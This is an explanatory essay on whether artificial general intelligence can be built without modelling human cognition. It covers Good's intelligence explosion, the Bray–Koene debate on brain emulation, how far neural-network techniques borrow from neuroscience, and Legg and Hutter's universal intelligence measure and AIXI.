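# Whether artificial general intelligence can be built without modelling human cognition

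## The claim and the dispute it answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that an earlier author had used it. Researchers still disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills.

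Some critics hold that no machine will reach general intelligence until science understands the human brain. The opposing view, called the separability claim, is that people can specify and build general intelligence without modelling human cognition. Here, a model of human cognition is a description of how human minds work, at any level from cells to behaviour, that engineers use to build a system.

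Much of the interest in the question comes from the idea of a singularity, a period of very rapid change that some forecasters expect once machines exceed human intelligence and improve their own successors. In the 2012 Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues write that every account of a singularity includes accelerating technical progress and an eventual break with earlier history. They also distinguish a singularity caused by software, which is the kind the separability claim concerns, from one caused by biologically or technically enhanced humans.

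Artificial neural networks and learning algorithms both recur in the dispute. An artificial neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Its inventors based the idea loosely on nerve cells. A learning algorithm uses data to adjust a system, and in a neural network it strengthens or weakens the connections until the network does its task well.

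Whole brain emulation copies the brain far more literally. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a plan to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model accurate enough to behave in essentially the same way. They distinguish emulation from simulation mathematically. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rule F, simulates the original if the same inputs give the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the original only if F also matches f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two copies diverge, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard under which the model's error stays below the brain's own noise.

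Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

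### Good's intelligence explosion

Eden and colleagues trace the present sense of the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, as quoted in a 1958 tribute. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

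B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be a waste of effort, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, they could quite probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this guess. His argument also doesn't justify the word "unquestionably", because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin until the series levelled off.

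These steps don't mention the brain, but Good opened the same paper by stating that designers "need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that people would probably build it in their own image. Only the later machines, designed by ultraintelligent machines, might work on principles that nobody could guess in advance. Good, who named the intelligence explosion, therefore held something close to the critics' view of how to start one.

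Good did not ask for a complete theory, though. If the designers chose the network's parameters well, it would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, and its teachers would need to know little more about meaning than a child's teacher does. Good also saw a reason to doubt that the machine had to match the brain's enormous parallelism. Because nerve cells are unreliable, the brain may perform many more operations than a computer with reliable parts would need.

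### Bray's two questions

The dispute took its present shape around 2012, after several neuroscientists made bold public promises. Henry Markram told a TED conference in 2009 that a team could build a human brain within ten years. At the 2010 Singularity Summit, Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute gave a talk titled "Reverse Engineering of the Brain is Within Reach". Dennis Bray, a Cambridge biologist, answered them in "Brain Versus Machine", a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. Bray recalls a young man with the motor neuron disease ALS who came to the microphone on a gurney after Sejnowski's talk. ALS involves faulty release of glutamate, the chemical signal used by the cells Sejnowski had modelled. The man asked why nobody could cure the disease if researchers understood those cells so well.

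Bray treats function and structure as separate questions, asking how far machines can perform the same mental functions as people and how closely their workings resemble the brain's.

Bray was optimistic about function. Watson, an IBM computer, had beaten two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, coping with puns and allusions in colloquial English. Bray thought that within a decade machines could at least match people in any intellectual task that someone specified. They would use their own methods, because software engineers in general "neither know nor care about anatomy or neurophysiology". This is a large concession from a biologist, but it does not extend to AGI. A separate machine for each specified task is not AGI, and Bray thought a robot that could walk, talk, recognise faces and find prime numbers all at once was still a long way off.

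Bray was scathing about attempts to copy the brain's structure. In 2008 Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman modelled part of the mammalian brain with up to a million neurons and a billion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The following year an IBM team modelled a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, and compared the result to a cat's brain. It reached that size by reducing each neuron to little more than a switch. Bray considered the IBM model less useful than an electric kettle. It produced waves of activity but could not smell food or tell day from night.

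Modellers who tried to add finer detail lacked the knowledge they needed. Even for the olfactory bulb, a fairly orderly region that processes smells, nobody had a synapse-by-synapse wiring diagram, so modellers had to assign connections by statistical guesswork. In the mouse's auditory cortex, researchers who observed single synapses found that those on one neuron could respond to different tones, in no apparent order. A living brain also keeps rewiring itself as the animal learns.

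Bray rejects the advice to forget about the brain and carry on engineering. Brains perform many functions at once, change throughout life, and belong to creatures that care what happens to them. When Watson bet the oddly exact sum of 6,435 dollars during the quiz, the audience laughed. Bray observes that a programmer could correct the betting habit in five minutes, but nobody knew how to make Watson mind the laughter. Bray suspects that the missing ingredient is evolution. Watson never had to compete for survival, and Bray thinks machines are unlikely to compete directly with living brains unless their design includes some element of natural selection.

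Flexibility is part of general intelligence on any account, so a machine without it falls short. Minding laughter carries less weight as a reason, since Watson won without it. Nor do the shortcomings of machines in 2012 show that copying biology would fix them. Bray had wavered on this point. *Brain vs. Machine*, Bray's shorter version from 2011, contains the same two questions but closes with the thought that modelling every detail of the brain may be "a side issue in the grand sweep of things".

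### Koene's reply

Randal Koene, a computational neuroscientist, answered Bray in a comment printed after the chapter. Koene had an interest in the matter, having attended the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's study, as MIRI's *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) records. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.)

Koene tells the man with ALS that being able to reverse engineer something does not mean being able to repair it. Building a working replica of a system from data is probably harder than collecting the data, and intervening in the existing system is probably harder still. For example, engineers design new computer chips all the time, but nobody repairs a faulty one.

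Koene then distinguishes replicating a brain from understanding it. Replication requires enough measurements to reproduce what each part does, while understanding requires grasping the strategy of the whole well enough to build other systems on it. Replication uses what engineers call system identification, which means choosing a level of detail and then finding functions that give the right outputs for each input. Bray had complained that models leave out the influence of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. Koene replies that if their effect is to switch many neurons from one mode to another, a single bit in the program could represent the switch. Sandberg and Bostrom had made the same distinction in 2008. In their view, an emulation needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its states change, and its builders might have all of that without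 any insight into how the parts produce intelligence.

Koene believes that Bray's arguments concern understanding, but several of them do not. For example, the missing wiring diagram of the olfactory bulb is a gap in measurement that hinders building a replica as much as developing a theory. Thirteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues report, researchers had reconstructed several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain, but no method had captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Nor did anyone know which biological details a faithful emulation requires, so whether one bit can replace a microRNA remains an open empirical question.

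The distinction still matters to the separability claim. If emulation worked, it would produce an intelligent machine that nobody understood, which would show that machine intelligence does not require a theory of the brain. But an emulation is also the most literal model of human cognition that anyone could build, so it would not show that engineers can manage without such a model. To show that, they would need what Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in an earlier chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, call "de novo AI", intelligent software that people invent afresh.

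### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2012, the journal *Nature* marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth by asking four scientists and entrepreneurs, "Is the brain a good model for machine intelligence?" (*Turing centenary*, 2012).

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, complained that engineers who copy the brain are copying a picture of it that came from computing in the first place. In 1936 Turing based the theory of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of neurons as circuits of logic gates, because a neuron either fires or does not. Computational neuroscientists have assumed ever since that the brain is a computer. Brooks offered no alternative beyond the hope that "brave and bright souls" would find new models. His complaint is awkward for both sides, because it also casts doubt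 on the assumption that familiar kinds of computation are enough for intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London, argued that AI researchers should study the brain. They had mostly ignored it as a source of algorithms, he said, although they now had tools for looking inside it. Discoveries such as grid cells, which animals use for navigation, might suggest new programs. Finding that the brain uses something similar to an existing algorithm might also confirm that the algorithm belongs in a general system. Hassabis wanted to copy the brain at the level of algorithms and representations, well above the proteins and synapses that concerned Bray.

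In Bray's own contribution, the answer depends on the aim. To build machines that are "ever more intelligent and dexterous", engineers should use copper and silicon. To reproduce the human brain, with its sense of self, they would need other materials, perhaps components that resemble cells. Bray comes closer to the separability claim here than in the book chapter, because making machines more intelligent and reproducing the human brain are now separate projects.

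Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist in Jerusalem and co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, based his argument on the differences between brains and computer hardware. Signals in the brain travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly than those in a modern processor, and the brain compensates with layers of units working in parallel. A computer has speed and almost unlimited memory, so it can use methods that a brain cannot. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, evaluated some 200 million moves a second. Mobileye's pedestrian detector learned from millions of pictures, far more than a person needs. Yet Shashua also wrote that an intimate understanding of how cognitive tasks work at the level of algorithms would let AI "grow in leaps and bounds".

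### Possible in principle, or the quickest route

None of the four contributors argued that general intelligence is impossible without a model of the brain. Hassabis and Shashua disagree about where to look for good ideas, and Hassabis has made the fullest case for looking to the brain. In 2010 he told The Kurzweil Library, for *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". His reasoning appears in a later review, *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis and colleagues, 2017), which starts from the premise that the space of possible designs is vast and that working ones are probably very rare. The human brain is the only existing proof that such intelligence is possible, so it makes sense to search near it.

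The 2017 argument is good reasoning about where to search, but it does not show that every working design resembles a brain. An existence proof establishes only that there is at least one solution. Somebody could therefore accept both the 2017 argument and the separability claim.

The two conclusions also call for different evidence. A single general system that owed nothing to the study of minds would prove that one can be built that way, but not that this was the quickest route. Establishing the quickest route would require comparing research programmes, including some that nobody has pursued with equal money and talent. Neural networks make the comparison even harder because each side can claim their successes. McCulloch and Pitts began with nerve cells, but Bray found only "a tenuous link to living tissue" in the networks of 2012.

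The usual analogy with flight runs into the same difficulty. Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) retells the physicist Max Tegmark's version, which contrasts Clément Ader, who imitated flying animals, with the Wright brothers, who built wind tunnels and tested what worked. Ader's machine was largely uncontrollable, and the Wrights' approach won. But in that account Ader may have been first off the ground, covering several hundred metres, so imitation gave an early start even though engineering produced the useful aircraft. The Wrights were also studying flight itself, and it is uncertain whether AI has a comparable science of intelligence.

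Speed matters to anyone who forecasts a singularity, because the fastest route will be the one that produces it. Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people will look back on the present as the "foothills of the singularity". If he is right, a slow route that exists only in principle may never be used, but the separability claim asserts only that such a route exists.

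### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the case for separability runs as follows.

1. A singularity needs only superior problem-solving, including the design of machines.
2. People can specify that ability without describing human minds.
3. The ability can exist without the rest of human mental life.
4. Algorithms, data and hardware can produce it without a theory of the brain.

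Therefore, engineers can build the intelligence that a singularity needs without modelling human cognition.

Premise 1 is Good's argument without the guesses about neural circuitry. It specifies the mental ability that matters and contains no forecast, so it could be true even if improvement levelled off early and no singularity occurred.

In support of Premise 2, Muehlhauser and Salamon in *Singularity Hypotheses* define intelligence without mentioning any human trait, as an agent's capacity to achieve its goals efficiently across many domains. Current tests of AGI, by contrast, use humans as the reference. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* relies on a taxonomy of human cognition, and the scoring scheme in *A Definition of AGI* starts from human abilities, on the grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. But a list of tasks that people can do does not explain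 how they do them, and Premise 2 requires only the list or something more abstract.

Muehlhauser and Salamon defend Premise 3 with chess programs, which pursue a goal effectively without being conscious. The example shows that pursuing a goal does not require consciousness, but it doesn't settle whether pursuing many different goals in an unfamiliar world requires emotion, a body, or humanlike motives.

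Bray's optimism about function helps premise 4 most, and the sceptics also object to this premise most strongly. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, for instance, argue in the same book that each advance in explaining the mind uncovers more to explain, so progress slows. The premise also does not quite establish the conclusion, because a theory of the brain is only one kind of model of human cognition. A language model learns from what people have written, so its data might supply a detailed picture of human thought even if its builders knew no neuroscience. Whether such a system supports the separability claim or counts against it depends on what counts as "modelling".

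## What counts as modelling human cognition

Engineers can draw on humans in at least five ways when building a machine, and people who argue about whether artificial general intelligence requires modelling human cognition often have different ways in mind.

| Degree | What the builders do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating tissue | Reproduce a brain's cells and their connections | Whole brain emulation |
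| Copying algorithms | Find the procedure a brain uses for some task and program the same one | A navigation program that works as grid cells do |
| Borrowing an idea | Take a general principle from the study of brains or behaviour and develop it in whatever way works | Networks that recognise images in layers |
| Fitting human data | Adjust a system until its output matches what people do or write | A language model trained on human text |
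| Using a human yardstick | Compare a finished system with people | An exam that people and machines both sit |

The line between copying an algorithm and borrowing an idea is the hardest to draw, because every copy leaves something out. A practical test is to ask whether the builders would have to rewrite their program if biologists discovered that the brain works differently than expected. They would if they meant to copy the brain's algorithm, but not if they had only borrowed an idea and the program worked.

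### Marr's three levels

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels for explaining a brain or a machine, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The most abstract, computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same separately as together, and returning an item cancels its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers the steps, such as writing prices in Arabic numerals and adding the right-hand digits first. The level of hardware implementation covers the physical parts. Different hardware can run the same algorithm, so a child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register. Two programmers once built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction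 set, that ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for noughts and crosses.

In Marr's terms, emulation works at the level of hardware, and copying an algorithm works at the level of the algorithm. Someone who borrows an idea often takes only the problem, which belongs to computational theory, and a rough hint about how to solve it. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, since many algorithms can solve any given problem and many kinds of hardware can run any given algorithm. Computational theory also need not be about people. The theory of addition is true of anything that adds, so an engineer who learned it by watching cashiers would not have modelled how cashiers think.

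Marr's own research shows what copying an algorithm involves. He and Tomaso Poggio studied how the brain matches the images from the two eyes to recover depth. They published an algorithm in 1976, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. In 1979 they published another, which Marr believed was roughly right. The computational theory stayed the same. An engineer who only wanted a robot to judge distances would have had no reason to drop the 1976 algorithm because of those experiments.

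Hassabis and colleagues placed their 2017 programme at Marr's upper two levels and contrasted it with Markram's Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits closely. They called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", because only what works matters in engineering. By the test above, much of the programme is therefore borrowing, even though the researchers hoped to learn the brain's algorithms.

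Marr's levels classify explanations, so they don't cover fitting a system to human data or measuring it against human standards. A builder can train a system on human text, or give it an exam, without explaining the mind at any level.

### What engineers took from the brain and what they left out

The inventors of the artificial neuron knew it was an incomplete simplification. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a neuron either fires fully or not at all, that one active inhibitory input blocks it completely, and that the wiring never changes. In their model, a neuron with threshold θ fires at time t when at least θ of its excitatory inputs fired at t − 1 and none of its inhibitory inputs did.

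McCulloch and Pitts used such a network to account for an illusion in which a cold object feels hot when it briefly touches the skin. Their "heat" neuron fires if a heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if a cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. A longer touch keeps the cold receptor active and sets off the "cold" neuron instead. They knew that real neurons change their thresholds and that animals learn. They showed that a fixed network could imitate a changing one, but denied that this equivalence was "a factual explanation".

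Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 restored learning to the artificial neuron. Each connection had an adjustable weight, following the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that neural pathways grow stronger with use. A unit in a modern network computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are its inputs, the w's are its weights, b is an adjustable constant and f is a simple curve. The result is usually a graded number, so most modern units lack even all-or-none firing. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), a modern network needs between five and eight layers of these units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the nervous system, but later engineers kept the weighted connections and lost interest in whether the explanation was true.

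#### Convolutional networks

The design of convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, derives from experiments on cats. In work published from 1959 onwards, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the cats' visual cortex. Their "simple cells" responded to a pattern of light in one place, and their "complex cells" responded to a pattern over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that stacked layers of both kinds of cell, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

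Each unit in a convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights w to a different patch of the image x, so that y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b), summed over the positions (a, b) in the grid. A layer of 10,000 units that each cover a patch of five by five pixels needs only 25 weights, instead of the 250,000 it would need if each unit had its own.

The cells in a cat's brain do not share weights in this way. In the 1959 study, they responded to areas of the visual field that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and had differently arranged zones of excitation and inhibition. Thirty-six cells responded through only one eye and nine through either. Hubel and Wiesel later found that these areas grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Fukushima's assumption that the units were shifted copies of one another therefore contradicted the biology, but it made the networks practical to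 train. It is justified by a property of pictures, since a face can appear anywhere in the frame.

#### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward), a system often has to estimate how much reward will follow from its present situation. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate at every step instead of waiting for the final outcome. If the system moves from situation s to s′ and receives reward r, it calculates the error

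δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds αδ to V(s). Here V is the estimated future reward, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto approached this problem partly through animal psychology. A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell can then learn to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if no food follows. In the equation, the bell's acquired value makes δ positive when the bell follows the light, so the light gains value too. But they did not get the algorithm directly from the animal data. They published a model of conditioning in 1981, and Sutton published his general account of temporal-difference methods only in 1988, after years of work on the formal problem.

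Ideas then passed from reinforcement learning to neuroscience. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine-releasing cells behave much like δ. They fire at an unexpected reward, shift their firing to the cue once the animal has learned it, and pause if the reward doesn't arrive. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues write that findings about both animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. The dates support the claim about behaviour better than the one about neural activity.

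#### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network with many layers, came from calculus. The program measures the error E in the network's output, works out how E would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces E: w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is the step size. It calculates these slopes by applying the chain rule layer by layer, backwards from the output. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so a brain that did the same would need a return path with connection strengths that matched those of the forward path.

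Backpropagation, a method for training layered neural networks, came from mathematics, and Quanta Magazine describes it as not directly based in neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but they point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, working together in the 1980s under the name "parallel distributed processing", were the first to recognise its importance for intelligence. Brain science contributed researchers who wanted to train these networks.

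#### Attention

The transformer, the design behind most language models, depends on an operation called attention. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it multiplies that word's query by the key of every available word, divides each product by √d, where d is the length of the lists, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average the values, which gives the word's new representation.

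Hassabis and colleagues connect attention in AI with the way primates look at a scene, concentrating on one region after another. Some earlier image networks followed this quite closely, taking a series of "glimpses" and choosing where to look next. Other networks used attention to select items from their own memory. Attention is useful to a primate because it spares the brain from processing everything at once. The transformer lacks this feature, since it calculates a weight for every available pair of words in parallel.

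Zador and colleagues say only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" these networks. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, call the transformer's version of attention "rather abstract" but compare it to contextual modulation, in which local circuits alter the cortex's response to a new stimulus. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey that grew out of a university course, describe attention as mirroring cortical mechanisms. A similarity noticed afterwards is weak evidence that the inventors copied the brain.

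#### Experience replay

Experience replay is closer to a copied algorithm. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, stored past experiences and trained on them again later. Hassabis and colleagues say that this came directly from theories in which the hippocampus records events quickly and helps the slower cortex learn from them. But Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in reinforcement learning in 1992, before the 1995 paper they cite for the theory. Neuroscience may have given DeepMind a reason to take the technique seriously, which is the second use Hassabis proposed for it in 2012, but DeepMind could also have found the technique in earlier reinforcement learning research.

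### How much AI owes to brain science

Zador and colleagues call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) makes nearly as strong a claim, that advances in deep learning were enabled "in large part" by breakthroughs in neuroscience. In a personal statement printed with the 2026 workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, Anthony Zador describes the history of AI as one of borrowing from neuroscience, "squinting", and translating what was borrowed into algorithms.

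Several scientists who spoke to Quanta Magazine in 2025 were struck by how little artificial and biological neurons have in common. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, called McCulloch and Pitts's scheme "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. His counterexample is a single maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, whose firing rate signals how far the body has stretched. Poggio, Marr's former collaborator, called artificial neurons "caricatures" of real ones. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris said that AI researchers were "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

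These statements conflict less than they seem to. Zador is talking about where ideas came from and Cobb about how closely the results resemble a brain, and a system can use ideas from the brain without closely resembling one. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "neuroscience" means. Hassabis and colleagues use the word in its widest sense, which includes psychology and the study of behaviour. On that definition, temporal-difference learning is a major contribution from neuroscience. If the word covers only the study of nervous tissue, most of the credit belongs to psychologists.

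The case that neuroscience drives AI progress is also weaker for recent years. Zador and colleagues admit that AI researchers now borrow from neuroscience far less often, and that what they do borrow is often based on findings that are decades old. The October 2026 draft of *NeuroAI and Beyond* reports impressive progress in both fields but describes them as "only loosely interconnected". If AI advanced quickly while the fields were loosely connected, new discoveries about the brain cannot explain much of the advance.

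Zador and colleagues suggest that a shortage of researchers trained in both subjects may explain why convolutional networks came so long after Hubel and Wiesel's work. But the networks also needed a training method, large collections of images and fast hardware. Quanta Magazine dates networks with dozens of layers to the 2010s, when programmers learned to run many calculations at once.

*Brain-inspired learning in artificial neural networks* (2023) gives a more modest account that fits the cases better. Neuroscience has more often suggested questions about how animals learn, and has seldom given AI ready-made solutions. Engineers might have reached some of the same answers without neuroscience. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, for example, already corrected its estimate of a position by comparing it with its estimates of later positions.

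AI could still have more to learn from brain science. Yulia Sandamirskaya, who co-organised the 2025 workshop, complains in the same report that the dominant approach "sidesteps almost everything interesting about the brain". She wants more neuroscience because AI has used too little of it. Zador also wants more, but his reason is that borrowing from it has worked. Both work in the field that would receive the money. In preliminary work in 2024, a team led by Srikanth Ramaswamy at Newcastle University found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. That result suggests biology can improve a network, but the comparison networks had learned without this feature.

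### Birds and aeroplanes

The pioneers of flight studied birds closely, which complicates the common argument that AI may not need brain science because aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Otto Lilienthal, who made many glider flights in the 1890s, published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889. The book drew on observations of storks and argued for curved wings over flat ones. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The Wrights controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings in a similar way.

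The Wrights left out the bird's flapping, feathers and muscles. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, while the Wrights used fixed wings, shaped by their wind-tunnel tests, for lift and propellers for thrust. The aeroplane was therefore a borrowed idea in the sense used here, like the convolutional network, and is a poor example of a machine designed without drawing on nature.

Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, because feathers make sense only to somebody who knows aerodynamics. The lift on a wing is L = ½ρv²SC, where ρ is air density, v is speed, S is wing area, and C is a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and angle. The same equation applies to storks and airliners. In the workshop report, Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University,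 says that brains and AI systems must both work out which internal changes will improve their performance, just as birds and aeroplanes must both deal with lift and friction.

If Richards is right, brains and machines may come to resemble each other without copying. Bray, writing in *Nature* alongside Brooks and Hassabis, similarly allowed that the nature of a task might impose broad similarities in organisation. This would give some support to both camps, because engineers could study the shared problem directly and also look for clues in an animal that has already solved it.

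Flight shows that a machine can perform a natural function by a different mechanism, but not that intelligence is a function of this kind. Lift can be measured, and engineers knew what an aeroplane had to do before they could build one, whereas intelligence may have no equally clear definition. An aeroplane also does only part of what a bird does. It cannot find its own food, heal a broken wing or raise young, and it does not need to, because passengers only want to fly. A critic of separability can accept all this and still argue that general intelligence is more like the full range of things a bird does than like flight alone.

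### What the separability claim must exclude

The separability claim has to exclude emulating the brain and copying its algorithms. Both methods rely on a description of how brains work, so an error in the description is also an error in the design. Critics who say that brain science must come first predict that engineers will need at least one of these methods. If the claim allowed them, it would no longer contradict the critics.

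Borrowing an idea from the study of the brain or mind should not by itself count as modelling human cognition. Otherwise every neural network would count because McCulloch and Pitts studied nerve cells, and the dispute would end without our learning what intelligence requires. Zador and colleagues also trace the architecture of ordinary computers to what von Neumann knew about the brain in the 1940s, so even a payroll program would count. But borrowings can add up. A designer who took memory, planning, attention and motivation from psychology, and connected them the way psychologists say the mind does, would have built a model of the mind even if each part were only a rough likeness.

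Premise 2 allows builders to compare a system with people without this counting as modelling human cognition, as long as they use the comparison only to measure the system. If they use people's answers to adjust the system, the test becomes a source of human data.

The separability claim has two versions, because a language model fitted to human data may pick up a description of the mind that its builders never supplied. The modest version is that general intelligence can be built without emulating the brain or copying its algorithms. The stronger version is that it can be built without fitting human data either. A language model that reached general intelligence would establish the modest version, since neither backpropagation nor the transformer's attention is a copy of a known brain algorithm. To establish the stronger version, engineers would need a system that became generally intelligent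 without learning from records of human thought.

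## Defining intelligence without reference to humans

Premise 2 of the argument for separability holds that people can specify superior problem-solving without describing human minds. Shane Legg, who had already proposed the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter made a thorough attempt to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because an IQ score only ranks someone within a group of people. A group of machines might differ in ability by many orders of magnitude, and it would change every time the technology improved.

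To define intelligence without reference to humans, Legg and Hutter first collected ten definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, had written about adapting to circumstances, and Robert Sternberg about achieving whatever a person wants in life. In most of the ten, an individual faces some situation, tries to succeed at something, and has to learn because the situation may be new. Legg and Hutter therefore defined an agent's intelligence as its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

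The wording of Legg and Hutter's definition came from the study of people, but it mentions neither people nor capacities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they allow that capacities no human has could produce the same effect. In Marr's terms, they specify the problem but not the algorithm for solving it.

### Universal intelligence

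To make the definition mathematical, Legg and Hutter model an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent, π, chooses an action, and the environment, μ, returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will work this out after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards to set the goal because a machine, like a dog, may not understand spoken instructions.

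The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment (one that a computer program could simulate) whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the average total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print them. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

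There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, for a reason that also applies to ordinary IQ tests. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers, but its next value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. This preference for simple explanations is known as Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter's weights reward agents that share it.

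The measure ranks simple agents in a plausible order. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels only at chess, a fairly complex environment that therefore carries little weight. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards after which observations would score higher. Remembering two steps instead of one would generally raise the score further, as would also planning two steps ahead. Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide. The planner climbs the slide for no immediate reward because it will earn more on the way down, while the shortsighted programs mostly stay at the bottom and collect a small reward.

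### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined before the measure existed. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action at step k of a life that lasts m steps:

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The square brackets show what each operation ranges over, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program q that produces the whole sequence of observations and rewards, past and future, when a universal computer U runs it with the agent's actions as input. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

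The rule is easiest to follow from right to left. AIXI weights every program that could be generating its world, with shorter programs getting more weight. It learns by dropping any program that contradicts what has happened. For each possible future, it adds up the rewards still to come. It then works backwards from the last step to the present, averaging over what the environment might do (Σ) and choosing its own best action (max). A chess program searches ahead in a similar way, but it is usually built to assume the opponent's strongest reply instead of averaging over possible replies.

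No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI is a specification rather than a working program. The specification strongly supports premise 2 because it describes an ideal problem-solver in one line, without any psychology. Hutter expected any model of human intelligence to be messy, but thought ideal rational behaviour captured the essence of intelligence and could have a complete formal definition.

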